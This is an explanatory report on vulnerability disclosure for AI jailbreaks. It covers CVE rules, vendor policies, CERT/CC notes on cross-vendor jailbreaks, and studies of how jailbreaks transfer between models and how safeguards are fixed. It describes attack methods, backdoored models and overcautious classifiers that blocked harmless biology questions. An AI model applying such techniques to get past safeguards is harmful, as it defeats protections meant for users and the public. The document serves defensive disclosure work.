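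MITRE thinks AI flaws differ less from other software flaws than many AI researchers believe. It defines a weakness by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or, as in AI, data, so a model's behaviour could count as a weakness even if no programmer made a mistake. That would help CNAs describe a model flaw, but they would still have to decide which product the record should name and what its maker should change.

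AI companies' disclosure policies make a similar distinction. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, which would have made it hard to begin a coordinated fix with the rest. Just 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Where policies set limits, they most consistently accepted reports of vulnerabilities in AI systems, which 91% declared in scope, and most often excluded reports about AI features, which 50% declared out of scope.

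## Can a jailbreak or other model flaw get a CVE number?

The CVE Program does not forbid CVE numbers for jailbreaks, but it leaves most decisions to the CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). OpenAI, the CNA for its own products, has decided not to assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks. Without a CVE number or some other agreed name, two companies would struggle to tell whether they have the same flaw, and being able to tell is the first of the four conditions for a useful warning.

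### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

The CVE Program has a working group on AI. The group surveyed its members about which AI flaws should get CVE numbers and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the program's minutes. In December 2024 the CVE Board discussed "guardrails" for AI flaws and wanted a date for the group's findings, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024).

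The group published a blog post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, on 18 February 2025, after taking comments from a parallel group that writes AI entries for the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). It then asked CNAs and other AI groups for feedback, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).

By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. It concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in the code that loads model files, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. According to the CVE Program's minutes for that month, participants still saw a need for precise guidance on how to tell vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

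Blog posts and playbooks only advise CNAs, whereas the program's rules bind them. The rules in force when the post appeared, which the CVE Program adopted in 2024, already covered AI. A CNA could not refuse a number solely because a product used AI or ran in the cloud, so it needed some other reason to turn down a jailbreak. Four tests in those rules matter most for model flaws:

- **Harm:** Does the flaw damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or let someone violate a security policy?
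- **Detection:** Does an attacker merely avoid being noticed? That should not normally count, unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails.
- **Tampering:** Has someone altered the product to make it malicious? If so, a CNA may treat it as a vulnerability.
- **Other people's risk:** Could the flaw cause significant harm, or do people outside the company need to act or assess their own risk? If so, the CNA should publish it and assign a number.

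### Three cases

Suppose a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. Nobody's private data has leaked, nobody has altered a system, and the service is still running. The jailbreak could still meet the second half of the harm test, but only if the developer's rule against such answers is a security policy. A company could reasonably see it as a content rule, like a web forum's ban on abusive posts.

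The detection test also weighs against assigning a CVE number to a jailbreak. Under this rule, an antivirus program's failure to catch a new virus is not a vulnerability, and a safeguard classifier's failure to catch a harmful request looks similar. A company that advertises a classifier as blocking weapons instructions might come under the exception, but a topic is broader than the "specific pattern" the exception describes. A CNA could reasonably decide either way, and one that cannot decide should assign a number. The decision is much easier if the jailbreak makes an AI agent delete someone else's files, since that is an ordinary security harm. CNAs already assign CVE numbers to prompt injections with similar effects.

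A poisoned model file can mean two things. An attacker may hide ordinary code in the file that runs when somebody loads the model. The fix is then a safer file format or safer loading software, and the CVE number belongs to the loading software. Or the attacker may create a backdoor by tampering with the training data, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger.

A backdoor fits the CVE system better than any other model flaw, because a record can identify the exact file, and users can check their own copy against it and stop using it if it matches. Identifying every affected model is harder if other developers have trained the model further, because their files will differ and the backdoor may still be there. The CVE rules also forbid assigning numbers to general-purpose malicious code, so if an attacker built the whole model to do harm, a CNA might treat it as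 malware instead of a vulnerable product.

In the third case, a model trained on private emails outputs one to a stranger. This is a loss of confidentiality, so it easily passes the harm test. The developer could filter the model's answers or retrain it without the emails, and if the model is hosted, customers would not need to do anything. The people whose emails leaked most need a warning, but they are unlikely to read CVE records.

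### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument against CVE numbers for models. NVIDIA makes many of the chips that AI runs on, and it also releases models and frameworks, the software that loads and runs models. The company argues that a model is a file of parameters that does nothing until a framework loads it, and that vulnerabilities are in the surrounding code.

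NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In an SQL injection, the database works as designed, and the application is at fault for letting the attacker's commands through. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise applying its parameters as trained, and that the application has failed to detect or limit the malicious request. It says the same about attackers who copy a model by sending it many queries, and about models that leak training data. In its view, the operator should control who can query the model and what it sends back.

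Before giving a model a number, NVIDIA would ask two questions:

1. Did the model fail at its intended job in a way that violated a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users identify and repair it?

NVIDIA thinks jailbreaks and other model flaws should almost never get CVE numbers. The exception is a deliberately poisoned model, because the bad weights are a particular file that people can track. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checking where a file came from to assigning a CVE.

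A CVE record saying that people can jailbreak a certain chatbot would not help anyone choose or repair one, because the same is true of every chatbot. But a particular jailbreak may work only on some models and versions, and a company that builds on one of those models could use a record of which ones are affected.

The first question is less convincing, because the CVE definition has no exception for products that work as designed. Spectre has CVE numbers even though the processors were guessing ahead as designed. CNAs should also assign CVE numbers to unsafe default settings, which someone chose deliberately. NVIDIA relies only on the half of the definition about confidentiality, integrity and availability. It leaves out the half about violating a security policy, which fits a jailbreak better.

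The database comparison is also imperfect because jailbreaks, unlike SQL injection, have no reliable remedy in the application, so developers also train the model itself to refuse. NVIDIA calls differential privacy, one of its remedies for leaked training data, a measure for the system around the model. But differential privacy usually involves adding random noise during training, in which case the developer is repairing the model.

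### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI (2025) calls jailbreaks vulnerabilities but does not give them CVE numbers. Its assignment policy, published in November, covers flaws that outsiders report and that could compromise its systems, its data or the software it distributes. The policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels.

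Hallucinations are easy to exclude. When a chatbot invents a court case, nobody has attacked it, and there would be too many such mistakes to record. A jailbreak is closer to a security problem because someone deliberately gets past a protection.

OpenAI also generally assigns numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, such as a program people install, not to flaws on its own servers. A jailbreak of ChatGPT would therefore be unlikely to get a number even if OpenAI dropped the first exclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic have since joined the CVE pilot for AI companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported, but the pilot does not cover flaws in the models themselves.

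The server rule seems to conflict with the CVE Program's ban on refusing a number solely because a product is in the cloud. OpenAI could answer that its reason is that customers have nothing to do, not that the product is in the cloud. But the program also recommends a number when a flaw could cause significant harm or when outsiders need to assess their own risk, even if they have nothing to install. This is only a recommendation, and the word "generally" in OpenAI's policy allows exceptions.

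OpenAI is clearer than many companies about what it excludes. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that some AI vendors state their position on AI vulnerabilities, some restrict what they accept, and others say nothing about them. Model providers were the most likely to include AI vulnerabilities explicitly, while many companies that build applications had generic policies that did not mention AI security. The policies focused on technical flaws, but most real AI incidents involved harmful content, which is what a jailbreak usually produces.

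### What a number would make people do

Before chatbots were common, CERT/CC staff asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVE numbers (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*).

Their first example was CERT/CC's own warning about classifiers trained by gradient descent, which attackers can cause to mislabel an input. They checked it against the CVE rules of the time:

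1. **Is it a vulnerability?** An attacker who can force errors at will breaks any policy on how many errors are acceptable, so a CNA could decide that it is.
2. **How many vulnerabilities are there?** Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. The flaw therefore belonged to the method and not to any one product, so it should get a single number.
3. **May CERT/CC assign the number?** The flaw was public and CERT/CC had handled the warning, so it could.

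There was also a precedent in CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in MD5, an algorithm that many products used to produce a short fingerprint of a file. Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules favoured giving gradient descent a CVE number.

Several of the authors and their fellow analysts were still reluctant to give the flaw a CVE number, and thought a class of weakness in the CWE would be better. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor could repair it, and some systems that use it never receive input from attackers. Many organisations also require their staff to fix known vulnerabilities promptly, and in practice "known" means having a CVE number. A number would have obliged staff to fix a flaw that they could only mitigate, by adding other layers of protection around the classifier.

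Spring and colleagues then considered giving CVE numbers to individual trained models. Researchers had printed a T-shirt pattern that stopped two well-known image-recognition models from detecting the wearer. A record for those two models could give more specific advice than a record for gradient descent, such as switching to infrared cameras, which a printed pattern is less likely to fool. But at the time attackers could defeat any model whose defences they knew, so every new release would have come with open CVE records. Researchers might also have stopped sharing their models if they thought a record reflected badly on them.

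A model flaw may already have received a CVE number. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in the Face ID system that unlocks its phones, by improving the machine-learning models. NVIDIA could reply that the record names Face ID, a product with a security function, rather than the model inside it. Even so, Apple was able to describe a repair to a model in an ordinary CVE record.

Severity scores were another problem. CVSS scores are based on a reasonable worst case, and since the same training method might be used in a car's autopilot, the gradient descent flaw scored 10.0, the same as Log4Shell. Spring and colleagues suspected that the fault was in CVSS. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic proposed a separate severity scale for jailbreaks in June 2026, modelled on CVSS, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale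 might help companies agree on how bad a jailbreak is, but they would still need a shared name for each jailbreak to be sure they were scoring the same one.

The analysts accepted that attackers could fool the classifiers, but they worried about what a number would require people to do. Most of the dispute over jailbreaks comes from the same worry. OpenAI uses the word "vulnerability" and NVIDIA agrees that attackers can make models misbehave, but neither wants a record that requires customers to repair something only the developer can change. According to the CVE Program's notes on its July 2026 forum, Ray Carney of Tenable pointed out that a record identifies a vulnerability but doesn't establish whether an organisation should fix it first. Numbering a jailbreak would do little harm if everyone read records that way, but as long as patching policies treat each record as an instruction,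 it will create work for people who can't do anything about the flaw.

Part of the disagreement, though, is over whether the term "security policy" covers a company's rules on harmful output. If it does, a jailbreak meets the CVE definition; otherwise, it usually doesn't.

### A broader category than vulnerability

Some AI researchers would avoid that question by setting up disclosure for "flaws", a broader category that includes problems unrelated to security. For example, a model that treats one group of people worse than another has a flaw, and it can cause harm without anyone attacking it. Longpre and colleagues use the term this way in their work on reporting.

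Because models are unpredictable and one bad answer may be a fluke, these proposals also require a report to include enough attempts to show statistically that the problem is real. One suggestion is to judge each model against its model card, in which the developer describes what the model is for and how it should behave. If the developer promises there that the model will refuse to help with weapons, a jailbreak that reliably gets such help is a flaw, whether or not anyone considers it a security matter.

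A company could get round this by writing a vague card that makes few promises. The broader category also doesn't help tell two flaws apart. A bias and a jailbreak could both count as flaws, but a rival would still need a description precise enough to check its own model. Someone would also have to run the new system, whereas CVE already has hundreds of numbering authorities and a public list. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for adding AI vulnerability standards to established systems such as CVE, though the company sells security products and would benefit if customers treated AI risks as part of security.

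### CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks

CERT/CC has already given jailbreaks public identifiers without using CVE. Its vulnerability notes have their own numbers, beginning with VU#, and can cover problems outside the CVE Program's scope.

In December 2024 CERT/CC told OpenAI about a jailbreak that Dave Kuszmar had reported, and 45 days later it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). CERT/CC staff had reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policies, then answered it anyway. OpenAI had mitigated the flaw by the time the note came out, and a spokesperson thanked CERT/CC for disclosing it.

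The second note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), followed on 25 April. Kuszmar had reported the first jailbreak and Jacob Liddle the second. Both affected ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot, and the first also affected Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on each service. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but thought the shared weakness made an attack more likely.

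| Company | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication | Status in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected by the first, unknown for the second |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | Unknown |

Two researchers and one coordinator had reached at least seven companies before publication, so the researchers did not have to contact each one themselves. The note does not show when, or whether, CERT/CC notified Microsoft.

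According to the note's summary, various vendors made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the note includes only DeepSeek's statement, from 27 March. DeepSeek said that its model had made up the supposedly secret internal details in the reported example, so nothing had leaked. It considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

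CERT/CC then marked DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although its summary lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The machine-readable version that CERT/CC publishes is more misleading because it lists only DeepSeek's product, marked as not affected. A program that relied on this version would find no affected products.

Neither note has a CVE number. The April note also omits the model versions, the dates of the repairs, and which companies made them. CERT/CC last revised it four days after publication. Someone reading it in late 2026 could learn that eight chatbots once had the same weakness, but not whether any of them still does.

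### What is a record for when customers have nothing to install?

The chatbots in CERT/CC's notes run on their makers' servers, so users have no patch to install. The CVE Program allows records for hosted services, but companies disagree about whether to publish them. Microsoft assigned a number to EchoLeak, the prompt injection flaw in Copilot, although it fixed the flaw itself. Under OpenAI's policy, a similar flaw in ChatGPT would generally get no number. Comparing the companies' record counts could therefore make Copilot look less secure just because Microsoft was more open. The question was contentious enough that the CVE Board proposed a panel on "no-action" records for a 2025 conference, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*.

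Such a record can prompt customers to check whether a flaw harmed them before it was repaired. A company that used Copilot, for example, might want to know whether anyone had stolen its emails. Most jailbreaks give customers no such reason to check, because the attacker is the user and takes nothing from anyone else's account. But a business that has built the model into its own product may still want to know about a jailbreak. If its homework helper could have given children instructions for making drugs, it might add its own filter or choose another model.

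A record for a hosted service also has drawbacks. Someone has to write it and keep it accurate, and a scanner has nothing to look for. Organisations that only want to know what to patch can use the tag that marks such records to filter them out.

Other AI developers have the most to gain from a CVE record of a jailbreak, because they could test their own models for the same weakness. The shared CVE number for the Angle flaw similarly showed that Chrome and Apple's products had the same error. OpenAI's rule for hosted services does not account for these developers. OpenAI also promises to keep vulnerability reports confidential except from "relevant partners", which may or may not include rivals.

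To be useful to rivals, a record would have to cover all of their models. Products that fail in a similar way but share no code should normally get separate numbers, so the companies could publish eight unconnected records for one jailbreak. But separately designed products can share a number. Each of Spectre's numbers covers processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and Spring and colleagues concluded that gradient descent would get a single number because nobody knew how to use it securely. A CNA could make the same argument for a jailbreak that worked on every model, but it would be hard to defend once one of the companies had blocked the jailbreak.

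## Do rival models share flaws closely enough for one warning to serve them all?

A warning about a jailbreak is useful to rival developers only if their models have the same weakness. When a flaw is in a software component that AI products share, such as the LiteLLM gateway, anyone with an accurate list of each product's components and versions can tell which products have the flaw without attacking them.

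OpenAI and Google trained their models separately, so when a jailbreak works on both ChatGPT and Gemini, there is no shared component to look for in other companies' models. Someone has to try the jailbreak on a third company's model to learn whether it works there too.

### An early result

The best-known early evidence comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They wrote a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The search needs a model's weights, so they ran it on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight models. They then tested the strings, with 388 harmful requests, on commercial models whose weights they did not have.

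| Model | Complied with the plain request | Complied when the researchers added the strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of up to four strings worked, and PaLM 2 was sampled eight times per prompt. A single string did worse, succeeding at most 34.5% of the time on GPT-4. Even so, strings built on freely available models got past the safeguards of three rival companies. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published. The warning was urgent for OpenAI, but Claude 2 barely had the problem, although the researchers got it to comply in some cases with extra manual work.

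### Why separately trained models fail alike

Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this was why their jailbreak strings worked so well on OpenAI's models. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested the idea on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025).

They first measured how alike the models were on the inside. Each model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers as it processes it. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found the 100 other prompts whose numbers were closest. If *G* and *G′* are the sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, the similarity of the models is

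|*G* ∩ *G′*| / |*G* ∪ *G′*|

or the pairs that both models have, divided by the pairs that at least one has. If two models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

The researchers then gave every model 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten answers to each. The more alike two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score does not justify skipping the test.

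Next they trained one model to imitate another's answers, a method called distillation, using three pairs of models from different families. Although the imitators learned only from answers to harmless instructions, jailbreaks that worked on them became more effective against the original models in all three pairs. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The experiment did not include the large hosted models, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain.

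Several developers may also start from the same open-weight model and train it further. According to *One Leak Away* (2025), the resulting models inherit jailbreak weaknesses from the original, and an attacker with access only to the public original can use it to write prompts that work on them. As with a software component, a developer can name the base model in a list of suppliers. But further training changes the weights, so the list can identify which models to test but not which ones still have the weakness.

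Rival models that share neither outputs nor ancestors still train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach refusal. The evidence that this makes them fail alike is less direct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3, though those figures come from earlier work with other questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. If the pattern extends to jailbreaks, the leading models may share more weaknesses as they improve. But attackers provoke jailbreaks deliberately, and developers work much harder to prevent them than to prevent forecasting errors.

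### Where jailbreaks transfer and where they don't

Some techniques still work very widely. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into verse and tried them on 25 hosted and open-weight models. Hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and poems that a model converted from ordinary requests succeeded about 43% of the time. The rate was over 90% for some providers, so it must have been well below the average for others. The two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 note also worked on at least seven services.

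Other attacks transfer poorly between models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a small open-weight model to build attack images, much as Zou and colleagues had built text strings. The images had only limited success against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the paper attributes to the difference in size between the models.

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, found even less transfer. Contestants had tried to win prize money by talking an AI payment agent into sending money to people it was not allowed to pay. Uchibeke replayed their attacks on 14 models from eight companies. Of the 2,809 attacks on agents that could pay some people and not others, 73 beat at least one model, and only one beat as many as five. The agents had a narrow job with explicit rules, which is probably easier to defend than a general chatbot's refusals. Uchibeke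 ran each attack only once per model in each format, so another run might have added a few successes.

Public contests usually turn up some attacks that work on one model and others that work on several. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a contest in which most attacks suited one model and one task, but a significant minority worked on several models with small changes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack agents built on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Participants could adapt what worked on one model for the next, so part of the overlap may come from the attackers rather than from flaws the models share.

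Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models. They probably chose these attacks because releasing them was safe, so the 95 are not evidence of how often attacks that work on Qwen fail on other models.

These results differ largely because people tried to transfer different things. Developers often block an exact prompt once it has circulated, but the technique behind it may still work in a new form. However, exact prompts sometimes transfer too. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But a developer that tests only the reported wording may wrongly conclude that its model is safe, so the warning needs to describe the technique well enough for the recipient to write its own versions.

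### One set of attacks, four companies

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that compares companies' safeguards directly. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. They tried all 1,500 on four hosted models, with requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, they stopped testing an attack on a model in a given domain if it failed early screening. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

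| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs summarised in FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

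All four should have failed if jailbreaks were a weakness of language models in general. Timm and colleagues attribute the difference to more than a year of work by Anthropic and OpenAI on layered safeguards, such as classifiers. The tests went through the companies' ordinary interfaces, so they measured each model together with its safeguards, and the underlying models may be more alike than the results suggest. Two companies' models can share a weakness that attackers can exploit in only one company's product.

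Some techniques raised the attack success rate in every domain on both models that failed, Grok and Gemini, while others raised it on one model and did little on the other. A warning from one model's developer to the other's would often have been useful. The same warning would have been less useful to Anthropic and OpenAI, at least for these attacks.

Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The leaderboard also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested both fixed and adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5. Fixed disguises worked in 0.04% of attempts, which fits FAR.AI's result, but an attacking model that kept revising its prompts succeeded on 5% of requests.

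Franco also compared Fable 5 with two other Anthropic models. Using the same two methods against all three, he had a success rate of 2.7% against Fable 5, 5.8% against the older Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against the newer Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 on technical requests, such as writing exploits, and against Fable 5.1 on requests that involved manipulating people. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of its higher rate. By contrast, *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found nearly identical weaknesses across several GPT models. But a company can't assume that a result for one of its models holds for the next.

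### What would the "affected products" field contain?

The record for the Rejetto HFS flaw could identify the vulnerable software by its version number, because every copy of a version has the same code. A jailbreak record that named only "Claude" or "Gemini" would be far too broad. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems collect only the model's name, while developers need the version, the location and the means of access, such as a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A model's settings can also affect whether a jailbreak works. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering.

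A useful entry might therefore read: "Model X, version of 3 July, accessed through the API at the high reasoning setting, complied with 54 of 72 requests on 20 July." The entry needs the test date because the company can change a safeguard classifier without changing the model's name, so the result could be out of date a week later.

"Not affected" is harder to establish. If a jailbreak works on a model 5% of the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a tester who stopped at ten attempts would probably clear a vulnerable model. It takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The entry should give the number of failed attempts so that readers can decide whether that was enough.

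Without such testing, CERT/CC's notes left it unclear which chatbots shared a flaw. The April 2025 note listed the status of most companies as "Unknown". CERT/CC explains that its machine-readable format supports only "known affected" and "known not affected", so that version omitted those companies. The January 2025 note named only ChatGPT-4o, but readers could not safely conclude that other chatbots were immune.

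A coordinator can easily warn every company that runs a leading hosted model, but it can't tell which of them have the flaw without testing their models. Log4Shell posed almost the opposite problem, because the hard part was finding the copies of the flawed software. With open-weight models, a coordinator has to find the copies and also work out which ones have the flaw.

### Who would have to test whom?

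The person who finds a jailbreak can try it on rival chatbots as an ordinary customer. Retesting a known attack should take much less work than finding one, but testing a dozen models properly, with enough attempts on each, is still a lot of work for a volunteer. The finder also cannot see which safeguard stopped an attack, or test unreleased versions.

If a coordinator sends developers the technique, each can write variations, test them on its own models and fix what fails. But outsiders then depend on the companies to report the results, and in CERT/CC's April case only DeepSeek's statement appeared in the note.

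A developer could also test its competitors' models, and would then know their weaknesses. It might have a commercial reason to exaggerate its findings, and the competitors would have a reason to dispute them. Testing a jailbreak across several companies' models became important in June 2026, after someone reported a jailbreak of one company's model to the US government.

A neutral tester avoids some of this. Dziemian and colleagues ran attacks from their contest against all 13 models. They gave each participating company the data on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, and its British counterpart. A company therefore doesn't receive attacks that beat only its rivals' closed models, and it depends on the organisers to have tried them on its own. FAR.AI instead sent the leading companies an unredacted report before publication,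 which let them see the techniques that had worked on other models.

Testers could save effort by starting with the models most similar to the one that failed. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure would help them do this for open-weight models and their descendants. Outsiders couldn't use it on hosted models, because it requires access to a model's internal numbers. Dissimilar models sometimes share jailbreaks too, so testers could use the measure to order their tests but not to replace them.

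## Can a model flaw be fixed and kept secret like a software flaw?

Once a developer has confirmed that a jailbreak works on its model, it has to choose among several possible changes. None is quite the same as a software patch like Log4j's, where the maintainers could release a corrected version and tell everyone to install it.

### Ways to fix a model

| Fix | Delay | Side effects | How the developer checks it |
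|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model further | Usually the longest | May change answers on unrelated subjects | Repeats the tests from before the model's release |
| Train or update a safeguard classifier | About a day to a few weeks | Blocks some harmless requests | Tries known attacks, new variations and ordinary requests |
| Monitor accounts and ban attackers | Takes effect only after an attempt | May lock out honest researchers | Searches other accounts for the same technique |
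| Limit who can use the model or a feature | Can be immediate | Shuts out legitimate users | Confirms who still has access |

Further training changes the model itself but is too expensive to repeat for every report, which is one reason companies put a separate classifier around the model (Ming, Chen and colleagues, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, 2026). Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the group behind the safeguards leaderboard. Both sides may be right, since a developer can block a technique quickly and still need much longer to train the weakness out of the model.

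Ming and colleagues describe how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates the classifier it sells to businesses. Its staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each new threat, labelling examples, retraining the classifier, studying its mistakes and repeating the process. An automated system now takes 16 to 24 hours, about two of which are human work. Between April and June 2026 it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice.

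Sangfor releases an update only if the classifier scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one. The score falls when the classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. In a test of role-play prompts, the original classifier blocked 67% of the harmless requests. After the update for that threat, it blocked under 2%, so a fix does not always mean more refusals. The updated classifier still missed about 2% of the harmful requests.

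A developer that expects more harm from a missed attack may accept more refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks although it knows they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and on 7 August Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these substitutions by about 85% for biology questions. Most of the biology questions that the old safeguard diverted were therefore probably harmless, such as requests to explain a lab result. The old safeguard affected users for about 40 days, not counting the weeks in June when Anthropic had suspended access to the model.

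Monitoring can catch an attacker whose prompts got past the classifier, but only after the model has answered. Access limits apply earlier but affect more people. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic says it aims to block even authorised security testing on Fable 5 until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.

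A fix can come much faster when part of the problem is in the surrounding software. CAISI, the US testing body, found that it could take over another user's session in ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI released fixes within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute found more than a dozen flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. These led to product changes, stricter enforcement and further classifier training.

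### How does anyone know that the fix worked?

After a programmer corrects a memory error, others can inspect the code and confirm that the error is gone. Patches can be incomplete, as successive Log4j releases showed, but each release closed a specific hole. A safeguard on an AI model instead lowers the proportion of attacks that succeed, and testers have to estimate that proportion by attacking the model.

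*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic defined a serious flaw in classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers tried to find a single technique that would get answers to eight forbidden questions. A technique counted as a serious flaw if it worked on more than five of them, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

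| Classifier system | Testers' queries | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| New classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The rate halved, but the counts are small. If the previous and new classifiers were equally strong, and every query had the same chance of finding a flaw, a difference at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The result also depends on who is attacking. No paid tester got past the two-stage version on all eight questions with answers in close to full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

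Anthropic then built a final version. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a technique that got highly detailed answers to all eight questions. It would have refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the company's first system of this kind. Better engineering reduced both successful attacks and refusals of ordinary requests, at least on this one subject.

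The UK AI Security Institute uses a simpler measure, the time its own experts need to break a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the older one in about 10 minutes with a technique that was already public, and the newer one took over seven hours. Davies calls the measure rough, and his team has broken every model it has tested. He credits the progress more to targeted work by developers than to smarter models. Progress also varies by subject. One model took about five hours to break on requests about biological weapons and about 10 minutes on requests about other harmful subjects, so a developer that announces a fix needs to say which subjects it covers.

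### The arithmetic of trying again

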